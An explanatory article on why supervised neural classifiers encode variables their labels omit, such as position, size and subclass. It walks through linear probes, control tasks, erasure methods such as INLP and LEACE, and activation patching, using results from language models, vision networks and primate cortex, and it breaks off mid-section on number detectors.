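# Why supervised models encode variables their training labels never asked for

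## What a classifier is trained to do and what its labels leave out

In supervised learning, people collect examples, label each one, and let an algorithm adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. A network trained this way to sort inputs into categories is a classifier. Many classifiers also encode information that their labels don't include. For example, if a network is trained only to name objects, the numbers it computes along the way may encode each object's position, size and orientation in the picture. Researchers have found such information in models of images, faces, text and medical records, and have offered competing explanations for it.

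A hypothetical image set contains computer-drawn pictures of animals in five categories: cat, dog, sheep, cow and horse. Each category has about sixteen varied three-dimensional models, so the dogs include a terrier and a greyhound. For each picture, a program picks a model, draws it to scale, so that a horse takes up more of the frame than a cat, and pastes it at a random spot on a random photograph. The whole animal is always in view. Each picture's only label is its category, so its breed, size and position go unrecorded. Vision researchers use similar image sets. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2016) describes one with five categories and an average of sixteen models in each, in which a program sampled the size, position and rotation of every object from uniform distributions.

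### Encoder, head and loss

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input, and the numbers in the list are called activations. In image networks, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects, according to a review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015).

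We can divide the network into an encoder and a head. The encoder, h, turns a picture x into a representation h(x), and the head, the last part of the network, turns that representation into a label. The head is often a single linear layer with one list of weights, wₖ, for each category k. It scores each category by multiplying each weight by the corresponding activation and adding up the products. It then converts the five scores into probabilities that sum to one.

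Training needs a measure of error, and for classifiers the usual one is cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If the correct category is i, then

loss = −log [ exp(wᵢ · h(x)) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h(x)) ]

For a picture of a dog, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The training algorithm, gradient descent, computes how the average loss over a small batch of pictures would change with each weight in the encoder and head. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch. The label enters the loss formula only as the index i, so the dog's breed and its place in the frame don't affect which answer counts as correct.

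*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that what a representation must contain depends on the loss. Suppose two inputs belong to a category with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95. A system that only has to name the more likely category can treat the two alike. Cross-entropy also penalises wrong probabilities, so the representation must distinguish them. It must contain the probability of every category, but it need not contain anything else. Sevetlidis calls a representation sufficient if some head can make the best possible predictions from it, and minimal if it holds no information beyond what those predictions require. Every animal in the rendered set is recognisable, so the ideal probabilities are one for the right category and zero for the rest, and a minimal representation of these pictures would contain only the category.

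### Three kinds of unlabelled variable

An unlabelled variable is a property of the input that the training labels do not name. Breed, body size and position are all unlabelled in the animal pictures, but each relates to the label differently.

Breed is a subclass variable because it divides a labelled class into smaller groups. Every greyhound is labelled "dog", but so are dogs of other breeds. Sevetlidis used photographs of 277 species from 40 families and trained some encoders on the family labels alone, which made species a subclass variable for those encoders.

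Body size is a shared variable, meaning that several labels depend on it although none of them is a label for size. Cats are small and horses are large, so an animal's size narrows down its category. Size alone does not determine the category, since a big dog can outweigh a small sheep. It is relevant to all five classes, whereas breed subdivides a single class.

Position is a label-independent variable. The program chose it without regard to the animal, so it has the same distribution in every category. Vision researchers also call such variables category-orthogonal. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) use the term for the location, scale and orientation of objects, all of which they varied at random.

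A variable's kind depends on the training data. Size is shared in the animal pictures because the program draws to scale. If the program had drawn every animal at a random size, size would be label-independent, and if it had put all the horses on the left, position would help predict the category. The kinds can also overlap. Greyhounds are bigger than terriers, so a representation that contained size would also contain some information about breed.

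These distinctions matter because the three main explanations for unlabelled information cover different sets of variables. One is that nothing in the training loss removes the information. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that appending any extra quantity to a representation and giving it zero weight in the head leaves the predictions unchanged. That quantity could be breed, size or position, so the argument applies to all three kinds, but it shows only that a classifier can carry the information, not that it will.

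A second explanation is that gradient descent itself strengthens variables the label does not require. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for simple two-layer networks and background features that are independent of the label, as position is in the animal pictures.

The remaining explanation is that classification requires the network to recover the underlying variables that generated the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that this is true under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the classes sit around many centres, well spread out in the space of underlying variables. Body size helps to spread the centres of the animal classes, but random position does not, because its average is the same for cats and horses. The theorem therefore applies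 most directly to shared variables, and even if it explains why a network encodes size, position would still need another explanation.

### Why irrelevant variables seemed likely to disappear

We might expect a good classifier to discard information its labels do not need. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a classifier's higher layers "suppress irrelevant variations", and they gave a good argument for why those layers should. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white and rather wolf-like dog, may have very little in common pixel by pixel if the dog has moved or turned around. A Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look nearly identical. A recognition system has to detect the small differences between dog and wolf while ignoring the large differences caused by pose, lighting and background. LeCun and colleagues called this the selectivity–invariance dilemma,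 and they saw a stack of layers as the solution, with each layer making the representation both more selective and more invariant.

A rendered terrier in the top left corner affects different pixels from the same terrier in the bottom right. If each layer discarded some of the information about position, the head would eventually receive the same list of numbers for both pictures, and it would not have to learn "terrier" separately for each position. Thorat and colleagues remark that the field has traditionally described object categorisation in these terms, as the extraction of representations that are invariant to all category-orthogonal variables. The ideal representation in information bottleneck theory, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability*, likewise keeps everything relevant to the task and nothing else.

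This reasoning has a gap, because recognition only requires the output of the whole classifier to stay the same when the dog moves. The encoder can discard the dog's position, but it can also keep the position in its representation if the head gives it no weight.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to predict gender from photographs of faces, in a dataset where gender and race were almost uncorrelated. A second network, given only the classifier's last-layer representation, predicted the person's race correctly 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

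### Four claims about an encoded variable

The 62% figure shows that another model can recover race from the representation to some degree, but not that the gender classifier relied on race or that anyone could easily turn it into a race classifier. People who say that a network "has learned" an unlabelled variable may mean any of four things, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | What it means for the position of the dog | Test that can support it |
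|---|---|---|
| Readable | A separate model can predict the position from the representation | A linear probe, which is a linear model trained on the frozen representation, compared with the same probe on an untrained network |
| Reusable | A new head learns to locate dogs with little training | Transfer to a locating task, compared with a network trained from scratch |
| Used in the output | Changing the position information inside the network changes the predicted category | Activation patching, which copies activations from one picture's run into another's, or removal of the information |
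| Available as an ability | The system reliably locates dogs when the task calls for it | A direct test of that behaviour on varied pictures |

Whether a variable is readable from a representation depends on the reader. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, distinguish between encoding, where the representation and the variable share some information, and decodability, where a given family of readers can predict the variable to within a given error. Their example is a representation that stores only the square of a number. Suppose the number is a dog's horizontal distance from the middle of the frame, negative on the left and positive on the right. The square preserves how far off-centre the dog is but not which side it is on, so no reader can recover the dog's position, even though the representation carries a good deal of information about it. A probe's failure to predict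 a variable is therefore only weak evidence that the representation doesn't encode it.

A successful probe can also mislead, because the raw pixels already contain the dog's position and a powerful enough probe could extract it from them. Baker and colleagues give the retina as a similar case. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear probe can read that identity only after further processing. Researchers therefore usually prefer simple probes and compare trained networks with untrained ones. Song and Shmatikov's probe was a two-layer network, so their result does not show that a linear probe would have done as well.

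Whether a variable is reusable depends partly on its format and partly on how much labeled data is needed to extract it. A probe trained on tens of thousands of pictures with known positions might predict position accurately and still be of no help to someone who has only fifty. A transfer test can show whether the variable is useful with so little data if it limits the new training data and compares the result with a network trained from scratch. It does not show whether the original classifier relied on the variable.

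Su and Zhang give a short proof that being able to read a variable from a representation does not show that the classifier uses it. Suppose the representation consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs only the sign of Z. Copying the first number recovers M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore advise researchers to remove or change the information and check whether later computations change as expected.

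Trained networks show the same split. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks process an image as a set of patches called tokens. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count, so neither test can replace the other.

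Su and Zhang define use by what happens when the variable itself is changed, so a classifier uses position if moving the dog changes the distribution of its outputs. By that definition, a perfectly position-invariant classifier does not use position. But a network might need to work out where the dog is so that it can ignore clutter elsewhere and output "dog" wherever the dog is. Thorat and colleagues found evidence of this in recurrent networks, which feed the activity of later layers back to earlier ones. When they replaced the feedback for one picture with feedback from a version in which the object was somewhere else, accuracy fell by more than it did after a control disturbance of the same magnitude. Tests that alter a network's internal activations can detect this kind of use, which tests that only move the object in the picture may miss.

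Having an ability requires still more. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as measurable behaviour that stays significantly above a baseline and persists through minor changes in how the task is posed. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. The animal classifier can output only five category names, so no picture will make it report a position. If it is given a new head trained on positions, the combined system may locate dogs very well. On this definition the original classifier still lacked the ability, even though its encoder already did most of the computation needed to locate them.

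## How to test whether a classifier encodes a variable

A probe that predicts body size from the animal classifier's representation may be using only the category. If the probe can tell a horse from a cat, it can guess their sizes fairly well, even if the representation contains no other information about size. It therefore makes sense to measure how well the label alone predicts a variable before fitting any probe.

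### What the label gives away

In the rendered pictures, the category reveals nothing about an animal's position, something about its breed and a good deal about its size.

Cramér's V is a common measure of association between two categorical variables. It runs from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1, when one determines the other. We can calculate it for a set of 19,237 chest radiographs that He, Li and colleagues used in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) to study what image representations reveal about patients. The label was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the unlabelled variable was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat the condition.

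| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

If tubes were equally common in radiographs with and without a pneumothorax, about 1,423 × 3,196 / 19,237 = 236 radiographs would show both, but 1,253 do. For each of the four cells, we square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. The results add up to about 5,660. To get Cramér's V for a two-by-two table, we divide this sum by the number of radiographs and take the square root, so V = √(5,660 / 19,237) ≈ 0.54.

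A tube appears in 39% of the radiographs with a pneumothorax and in 1% of the others. This association is strong, but accuracy would not reveal it. Because 39% is less than half, someone who knew only the diagnosis would do best to guess "no tube" every time. That guess is right for 92.6% of the radiographs, the same as without the diagnosis.

He and colleagues therefore used a different score, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen radiograph with a tube gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and scoring each radiograph by its diagnosis alone gives 0.886. To measure what a representation adds, He and colleagues compared only radiographs with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis alone would score 0.5. Their predictors used representations from RAD-DINO, a network that learned from chest radiographs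 without diagnostic labels, and reached 0.934 across all the radiographs and 0.870 within a diagnosis. The representation clearly contained information about tubes that the diagnosis didn't supply. Because RAD-DINO is not a classifier, the result illustrates the method but doesn't show what training on labels would produce.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, made a similar comparison with networks that did learn from labels. They trained each network to recognise one of twelve attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling, and then tried to predict the other attributes. One predictor was given only the label, and they called what this predictor could infer the task's "fundamental leakage". Another was given the label and the network's last-layer representation. For every task, the second predictor guessed at least one other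 attribute better than the first did.

If no input makes the label completely certain, a representation that is useful for predicting the label provably reveals something about the input that the label does not. The proof doesn't identify which variables the representation will reveal, so researchers still have to test for the ones they care about.

### Fitting a linear probe

To test for position, a researcher freezes the classifier's weights, runs a few thousand pictures with known positions through it and saves the activations of every layer. The researcher then fits a separate linear model to each layer. For horizontal position, the model's prediction is

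ŷ = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the layer's representation of the picture, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the squared errors as small as possible. For a categorical variable such as breed, the probe has the same form as the classifier's head, with one list of weights for each breed.

The score must come from pictures that played no part in the fitting. For categories it is usually accuracy, the share of correct guesses. For continuous variables it is usually R², the share of the variance that the probe explains:

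R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true position and ȳ the average position. Suppose positions have a standard deviation of 60 pixels and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 30 pixels. Then R² is 1 − 900/3,600 = 0.75. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and a probe that does worse than that on new pictures gets a negative score.

R² also makes it easy to account for how much the label already predicts. Suppose guessing the average size for each category gives an R² of 0.75, and a probe for size reaches 0.80. The category leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, and the probe accounts for only a fifth of that quarter. A score of 0.80 would then be weak evidence that the network encodes differences in size among dogs.

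All the pictures of a given model should go into either the fitting set or the test set. If the same greyhound model appears in both, a probe can predict its size just by identifying the greyhound. He and colleagues split their radiographs by patient for this reason. Large representations make the problem worse. A linear probe on 768 activations can usually fit 700 pictures perfectly, whatever values they are assigned, so its score on the fitting pictures doesn't show whether the classifier encodes the variable.

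Non-linear probes, typically small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, can find variables that a linear probe misses, but they may do much of the computation themselves. A linear probe has the advantage of resembling the classifier's own head, so if it can read an animal's size from the last layer, a head could too. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because it is easy to do well on either one while ignoring the other.

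### Baselines for a probe's score

The simplest baseline for a probe is to always guess the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words. A linear probe on BERT's last layer predicted named-entity labels, which mark whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation, with 93.5% accuracy. Always guessing the most common label is right 86.1% of the time, because most words belong to no name.

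Running the same probe on the raw input shows how much was readable before the network processed it. If the animals were all white and the backgrounds all black, a linear probe could read position from the pixels. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the network shows what the architecture contributes. Image networks usually apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so even random filters pass on information about where things are. Researchers have also found units in networks with random weights that respond to particular numbers of objects. Since layers differ in size and structure, the fairest comparison is between the same layer of the trained and untrained networks.

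A probe can still beat all of these baselines by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

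| Probe and representation | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The non-linear probe learned the random tags with 92.8% accuracy. The same accuracy on a real grammatical property would have looked like excellent evidence that ELMo encodes it. On the real task, the two probes were almost equally accurate, so the non-linear probe's extra capacity mostly helped it memorize.

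The last two rows are harder to interpret. The untrained network, which put layers with random weights on top of ELMo's ordinary word representations, came within 0.3 points of the trained second layer. Judging by accuracy, training the second layer contributed almost nothing to encoding part of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained layers succeeds because each word is easy to identify, while the trained layer makes this harder and so forces the probe to rely on something more grammatical. This is plausible, but nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task. The difference therefore shows that words are harder to identify in the trained second layer, and is only indirect evidence that parts of speech are easier to read there.

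*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticises control tasks, because they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that representations cannot contain information about random labels. That assumption is wrong because any representation that identifies a word contains all the information needed to look up its random tag.

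Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probes, and researchers have adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a language model's activations from one run into another will succeed. Activations from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the chain they came from. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same place in the chain and trained a new probe on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

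A researcher could test the animal classifier the same way, by shuffling the recorded sizes among pictures of the same category and fitting the probe again. The new probe could still learn that horses are large, so if the original probe predicts size more accurately, the improvement must come from differences in size within a category.

### Measuring how easily a variable can be read

Accuracy and R² measure how well a probe predicts a variable, but not how much it had to learn to do so. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with description length, which is the length of the message needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, given the representations. A probe that memorises thousands of words requires a long message even if it is highly accurate.

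*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) proposes a measure for continuous variables called regression capacity. To apply it to an animal's horizontal position, we could divide the frame into five vertical strips. The representations of pictures with the animal in a given strip form a cloud of points, spread out because the pictures differ in breed, size and background. A linear readout succeeds if a single weighted sum gives every point in every cloud a value within a tolerance ε of the correct position for its strip.

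The next step is to project the representations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number at which a successful readout still exists at least half the time, and the regression capacity is

α = P / N_crit

where P is the number of strips and N_crit is the critical dimension. If an untrained network needs 20 dimensions for five strips, its capacity is 0.25. If training brings this down to 10, the capacity doubles, even if a probe on the full representation reads position equally well before and after. In a simplified model with spherical clouds, Slatton and colleagues showed that capacity rises as the clouds shrink or spread along fewer dimensions. In other words, position becomes easier to read when the other variables disturb the representation less.

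Regression capacity was tested on recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys looking at objects on varied backgrounds. Capacity for an object's size, horizontal position and vertical position rose from the raw pixels to V4, an intermediate visual area, and again to the inferior temporal cortex, a later one. Earlier researchers had found the same order with ordinary linear decoders. Regression capacity adds an estimate of how many neurons are needed to recover the variable to a given precision. However, it depends on whether a readout exists for the pictures already collected (here, five groups of 15), not on how well that readout would predict new ones. Like probe accuracy, it also needs an untrained baseline.

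### Variables that the task did not need

None of these measures shows whether the variable was useful for the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) controlled for this by making certain variables useless. They trained networks on natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs from the full set, in which tense varied.

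They then probed both kinds of network for tense, using test sentences whose verbs had not appeared in the probe's training data. The probe was a small network with 200 hidden units, and guessing would have scored 50%. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been constant in the probed network's training data and 82.9% when it had varied. They repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, and the gaps for this architecture were again less than one point.

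Most of the information about tense had come from the word representations the networks started with, which an earlier model had learned from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations instead, the scores for tense fell by about 20 points, to 63.1% and 63.8%, though the two networks still scored about the same. Both networks were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 13 points above chance an untrained network would have provided.

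In a further experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. Much like the random positions in the animal pictures, the c had no connection with the answer, yet a probe could tell from the network's representation whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but encoded less about the c, which suggests that spare capacity makes it easier to keep irrelevant information.

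Even a probe with good baselines therefore cannot show that the task required the variable, which is why researchers also intervene on the activations.

### Erasing a variable

In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, researchers remove a variable from a representation and see whether the network gets worse at its task. They remove the variable using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe to predict the variable, remove from the representation the directions the probe relied on, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe does better than always guessing the variable's most common value.

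Their first experiments left every word visible to BERT, which predicted the word at a given position with 94.1% accuracy. Erasing part of speech from the last layer reduced this to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage was specific to the directions that encoded part of speech. When they gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the erasure had removed little else the model needed.

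A linear probe could tell whether a word ended a phrase with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, a higher probe score was not associated with a larger effect from erasure.

BERT does sometimes use phrase boundaries. When the researchers hid the words and erased phrase endings from earlier layers instead, accuracy fell most for a middle layer. The result of an erasure test applies only to the layer where the variable was erased. The network may have used the variable earlier, or it may rebuild it later. After the researchers erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

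INLP also tends to remove far too much. To erase dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated part of the study with INLP and two newer methods. Mean projection removes the direction between the average representation of each class and the average of the rest. LEACE also uses class averages, but it changes the representation as little as possible.

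| Erased property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

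When INLP erased dependency labels from BERT, accuracy fell by 85 points, but random removal lowered it even more, so the result was no evidence that BERT used the labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing the labels with newer methods lowered accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, but this was more than random removal did, which strengthens the case that BERT uses them.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a class better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. Making the average representation of pictures with a dog on the left equal to that of pictures with a dog on the right therefore stops a linear probe from predicting the dog's side. To equalize these averages, the method rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the variable, and undoes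 the rescaling. The paper also describes applying the method to every layer in turn to keep later layers from rebuilding the variable.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes from the representations of face photographs in four image networks. On new photographs, linear predictors reached average AUROCs of only about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks still reached 0.86 to 0.90. If a classifier still performs well after position is erased, its later layers may be using position in a non-linear form.

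Erasing a shared variable can also remove information that separates the categories, whether or not the classifier relied on that variable. The average representations of large and small animals differ partly because horses differ from cats, so making the averages equal removes some of the information that distinguishes horses from cats. In the chest radiographs, erasing tubes with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear predictor of pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. When He and colleagues instead erased only the tube-related differences between radiographs with the same diagnosis, it fell only to 0.865. Erasing size within each category would therefore be a better test of whether the animal classifier uses size. The two methods should give similar results for position, since its average does not vary with the category.

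### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces part of a representation instead of removing it. Suppose that a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a greyhound, and 0.60 for a picture of the same greyhound drawn much larger. The researcher saves the activations from the second run and copies some of them into the first. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.67, the patch has reproduced (0.95 − 0.67) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 80% of the effect of enlarging the dog.

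It is important to copy only part of the representation. In a simple stack of layers, copying an entire layer makes everything after it identical to the second run, so the patch reproduces 100% of the effect whatever the layer encodes. Researchers may copy selected activations, or only the component along a direction associated with size. If d is a direction of length one, and h₁ and h₂ are the two representations, the patched representation is

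h₁ + [d · (h₂ − h₁)] d

A large effect shows that the copied activations influence the output for these pictures. It doesn't show that they encode only size, because the larger greyhound also hides more of the background. A useful control is to copy the same activations from a picture in which the dog is its normal size but the background is different. Patching can also create combinations of activations that no real picture would produce, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. If patching has no effect, the information may be reaching the output by another route.

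Patching position may leave the predicted category unchanged even if the network uses position, so researchers should also check whether accuracy or confidence drops, as Thorat and colleagues did.

Steering needs only one picture. The researcher adds αd, a multiple of the direction d, to the picture's representation h and observes how the output changes as α grows. If adding the size direction to the representations of sheep pictures makes "cow" steadily more likely, and subtracting it makes "cat" more likely, the later layers respond to that direction much as they would to size. A probe's weights can be a poor choice for d, because a probe also puts weight on activations that help it cancel out noise. The difference between the average representations of large and small animals is often a better choice, provided that the animals all belong to the same category.

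Almost any direction will change the output if α is large enough. A steering experiment should therefore keep α within the range that real pictures produce and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

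## Position, size, pose and number in object recognition networks

Because the animals' positions are random, any information a probe recovers about position must come from the image, not the category. Images like these provide the clearest evidence that recognition networks encode variables their labels leave out. Some of the best evidence comes from neuroscientists, who were asking the same question about the brain.

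### Position, size and pose

In 2016, Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo published a study of what linear readouts can recover from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, including boats, chairs, faces and fruits. Each image showed an object at a random position, size and pose (the way it was turned) on a randomly chosen photograph. They recorded from 126 sites in V4 and from a larger number in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that is important for recognising objects.

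They then fitted linear models to predict each variable from the recorded activity. Every property they measured was easier to predict from the later area, including position, which researchers often think of as a low-level feature. If the visual system discarded position as it computed category, position should have been harder to predict there.

Later processing cannot add information about position that the image lacks, but it can make position easier for a linear model to extract. Suppose the animals are all white, equally large and on a black background. An animal's horizontal position is then the average of the pixels' horizontal coordinates, weighted by their brightness:

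x̂ = Σ x · p(x, y) / Σ p(x, y)

where p(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x, y). The denominator is the same for every picture, so a linear probe on the pixels can compute this exactly. If the background is a photograph of a forest, the trees contribute to the sum too, and the result says little about the animal. A linear probe can succeed only if earlier processing has already begun to separate the animal from the trees. Recognising the animal requires much the same separation, which may be why position and category become easier to read together.

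Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image. The network had learned only to categorise photographs. None of its training images showed animals, although animals were one of the eight test categories. For every variable they tested, linear readouts did best on the top hidden layer, the last one before the output. LeCun and colleagues' argument about invariance would lead us to expect the least information about position in that layer.

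Hong and colleagues controlled object position in the test images, but not in the training photographs. In ordinary photographs, an object's position can help identify its category. For example, birds tend to appear higher in the frame than shoes. The network might therefore have encoded position because it helped with classification.

### Location in cluttered pictures

Thorat and colleagues ruled this out by randomising the training images as well. Their 20 categories were handwritten digits and types of clothing. Each image contained one intact object in one of its four quadrants, turned about 30 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise and scaled to about 0.9 or 1.5 times its original size. Scrambled pieces of seven other objects cluttered the rest of the image.

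The experiment used five trained copies of a small recurrent network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The network processed each image in four time steps, with feedback from each step to the next. On new images it named the right category 81.2% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Thorat and colleagues used linear readouts to decode horizontal location, vertical location, size and orientation. Each readout chose between two values, so chance accuracy was 50%. Averaged over layers and variables, accuracy was 65.2% at the first time step and rose to 73.0%, 82.5% and 84.9% over the next three. The variables were readable in every layer at every step. The paper did not report the same readouts for an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 65.2% came from training.

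The later improvement has a visible cause. In this network, feedback multiplies the ordinary signal:

activation = feedforward signal × (1 + feedback)

Feedback of −0.9 therefore reduces a signal to a tenth of its strength. Some of the feedback reached the image itself, and over the four steps it dimmed the clutter and left the intact object standing out. To do this, the network had to compute roughly where the object was, even though no label gave its location.

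To measure each variable's importance, Thorat and colleagues swapped in feedback from a version of the image in which only that variable was different, and used scrambled feedback as the control:

importance = (accuracy after scrambled feedback − accuracy after swapped feedback) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy were 80% and fell to 72% with scrambled feedback and 60% with swapped feedback, the importance would be 0.15. Location mattered in the feedback to the image at the third and fourth steps, when most of the clutter disappeared. Location, size and orientation all mattered in the feedback to the convolutional layers. But swapping the recurrent signal in the fully connected layer had no such effect, and removing that connection did not reduce accuracy.

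Thorat and colleagues also trained networks on the same objects without clutter. Location, size and orientation were even easier to read from these networks, but swapping the feedback to the image had no effect, and swapping it elsewhere had very little effect. So the networks with higher probe scores used these variables less. Whether the animal classifier uses position to ignore the background may likewise depend on how confusing the backgrounds were during training.

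When Thorat and colleagues replaced the digits with Japanese characters the network had never seen, location, size and orientation remained about as readable as before, even though a linear readout could barely tell the categories apart.

### Whether identity and position stay separate

The brain and these networks may still organise the information differently. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that object representations become more tolerant of transformations from lower to higher areas of human visual cortex, but less tolerant from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks.

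Tolerance here means that the relationships between objects stay the same when the objects move or change in some other way. It does not require position to disappear. Suppose a layer represents each picture as the sum of a part for the animal and a part for its position:

h(animal, position) = u(animal) + v(position)

If a layer's activations are the sum u(category) + v(position), the difference between the activations for a dog and a cat at the same position is always u(dog) − u(cat). The representation is therefore perfectly tolerant of changes in position, but a linear probe could still read position from v. If moving a dog changed the activations differently from moving a cat, that difference would depend on position. Tolerance would then be lower, though both category and position might still be readable.

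The two sets of findings are compatible because later layers of convolutional networks may make position easier to read while also mixing it with identity more than later brain areas do. The paper suggests that the networks learn to group all the views they have seen under one label, without keeping the relationships among objects constant, but the fall in tolerance does not establish how the grouping works.

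If the way an animal classifier encodes position depends on which animal is in the image, a position probe fitted only to images of dogs may fail on horses. Researchers should fit the probe to some categories and test it on others before concluding that the network has a general code for position.

### Number detectors in trained and untrained networks

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for a more abstract variable, number. They trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The network classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the layers that assigned categories and showed the network 336 pictures, each containing 1 to 30 dots.

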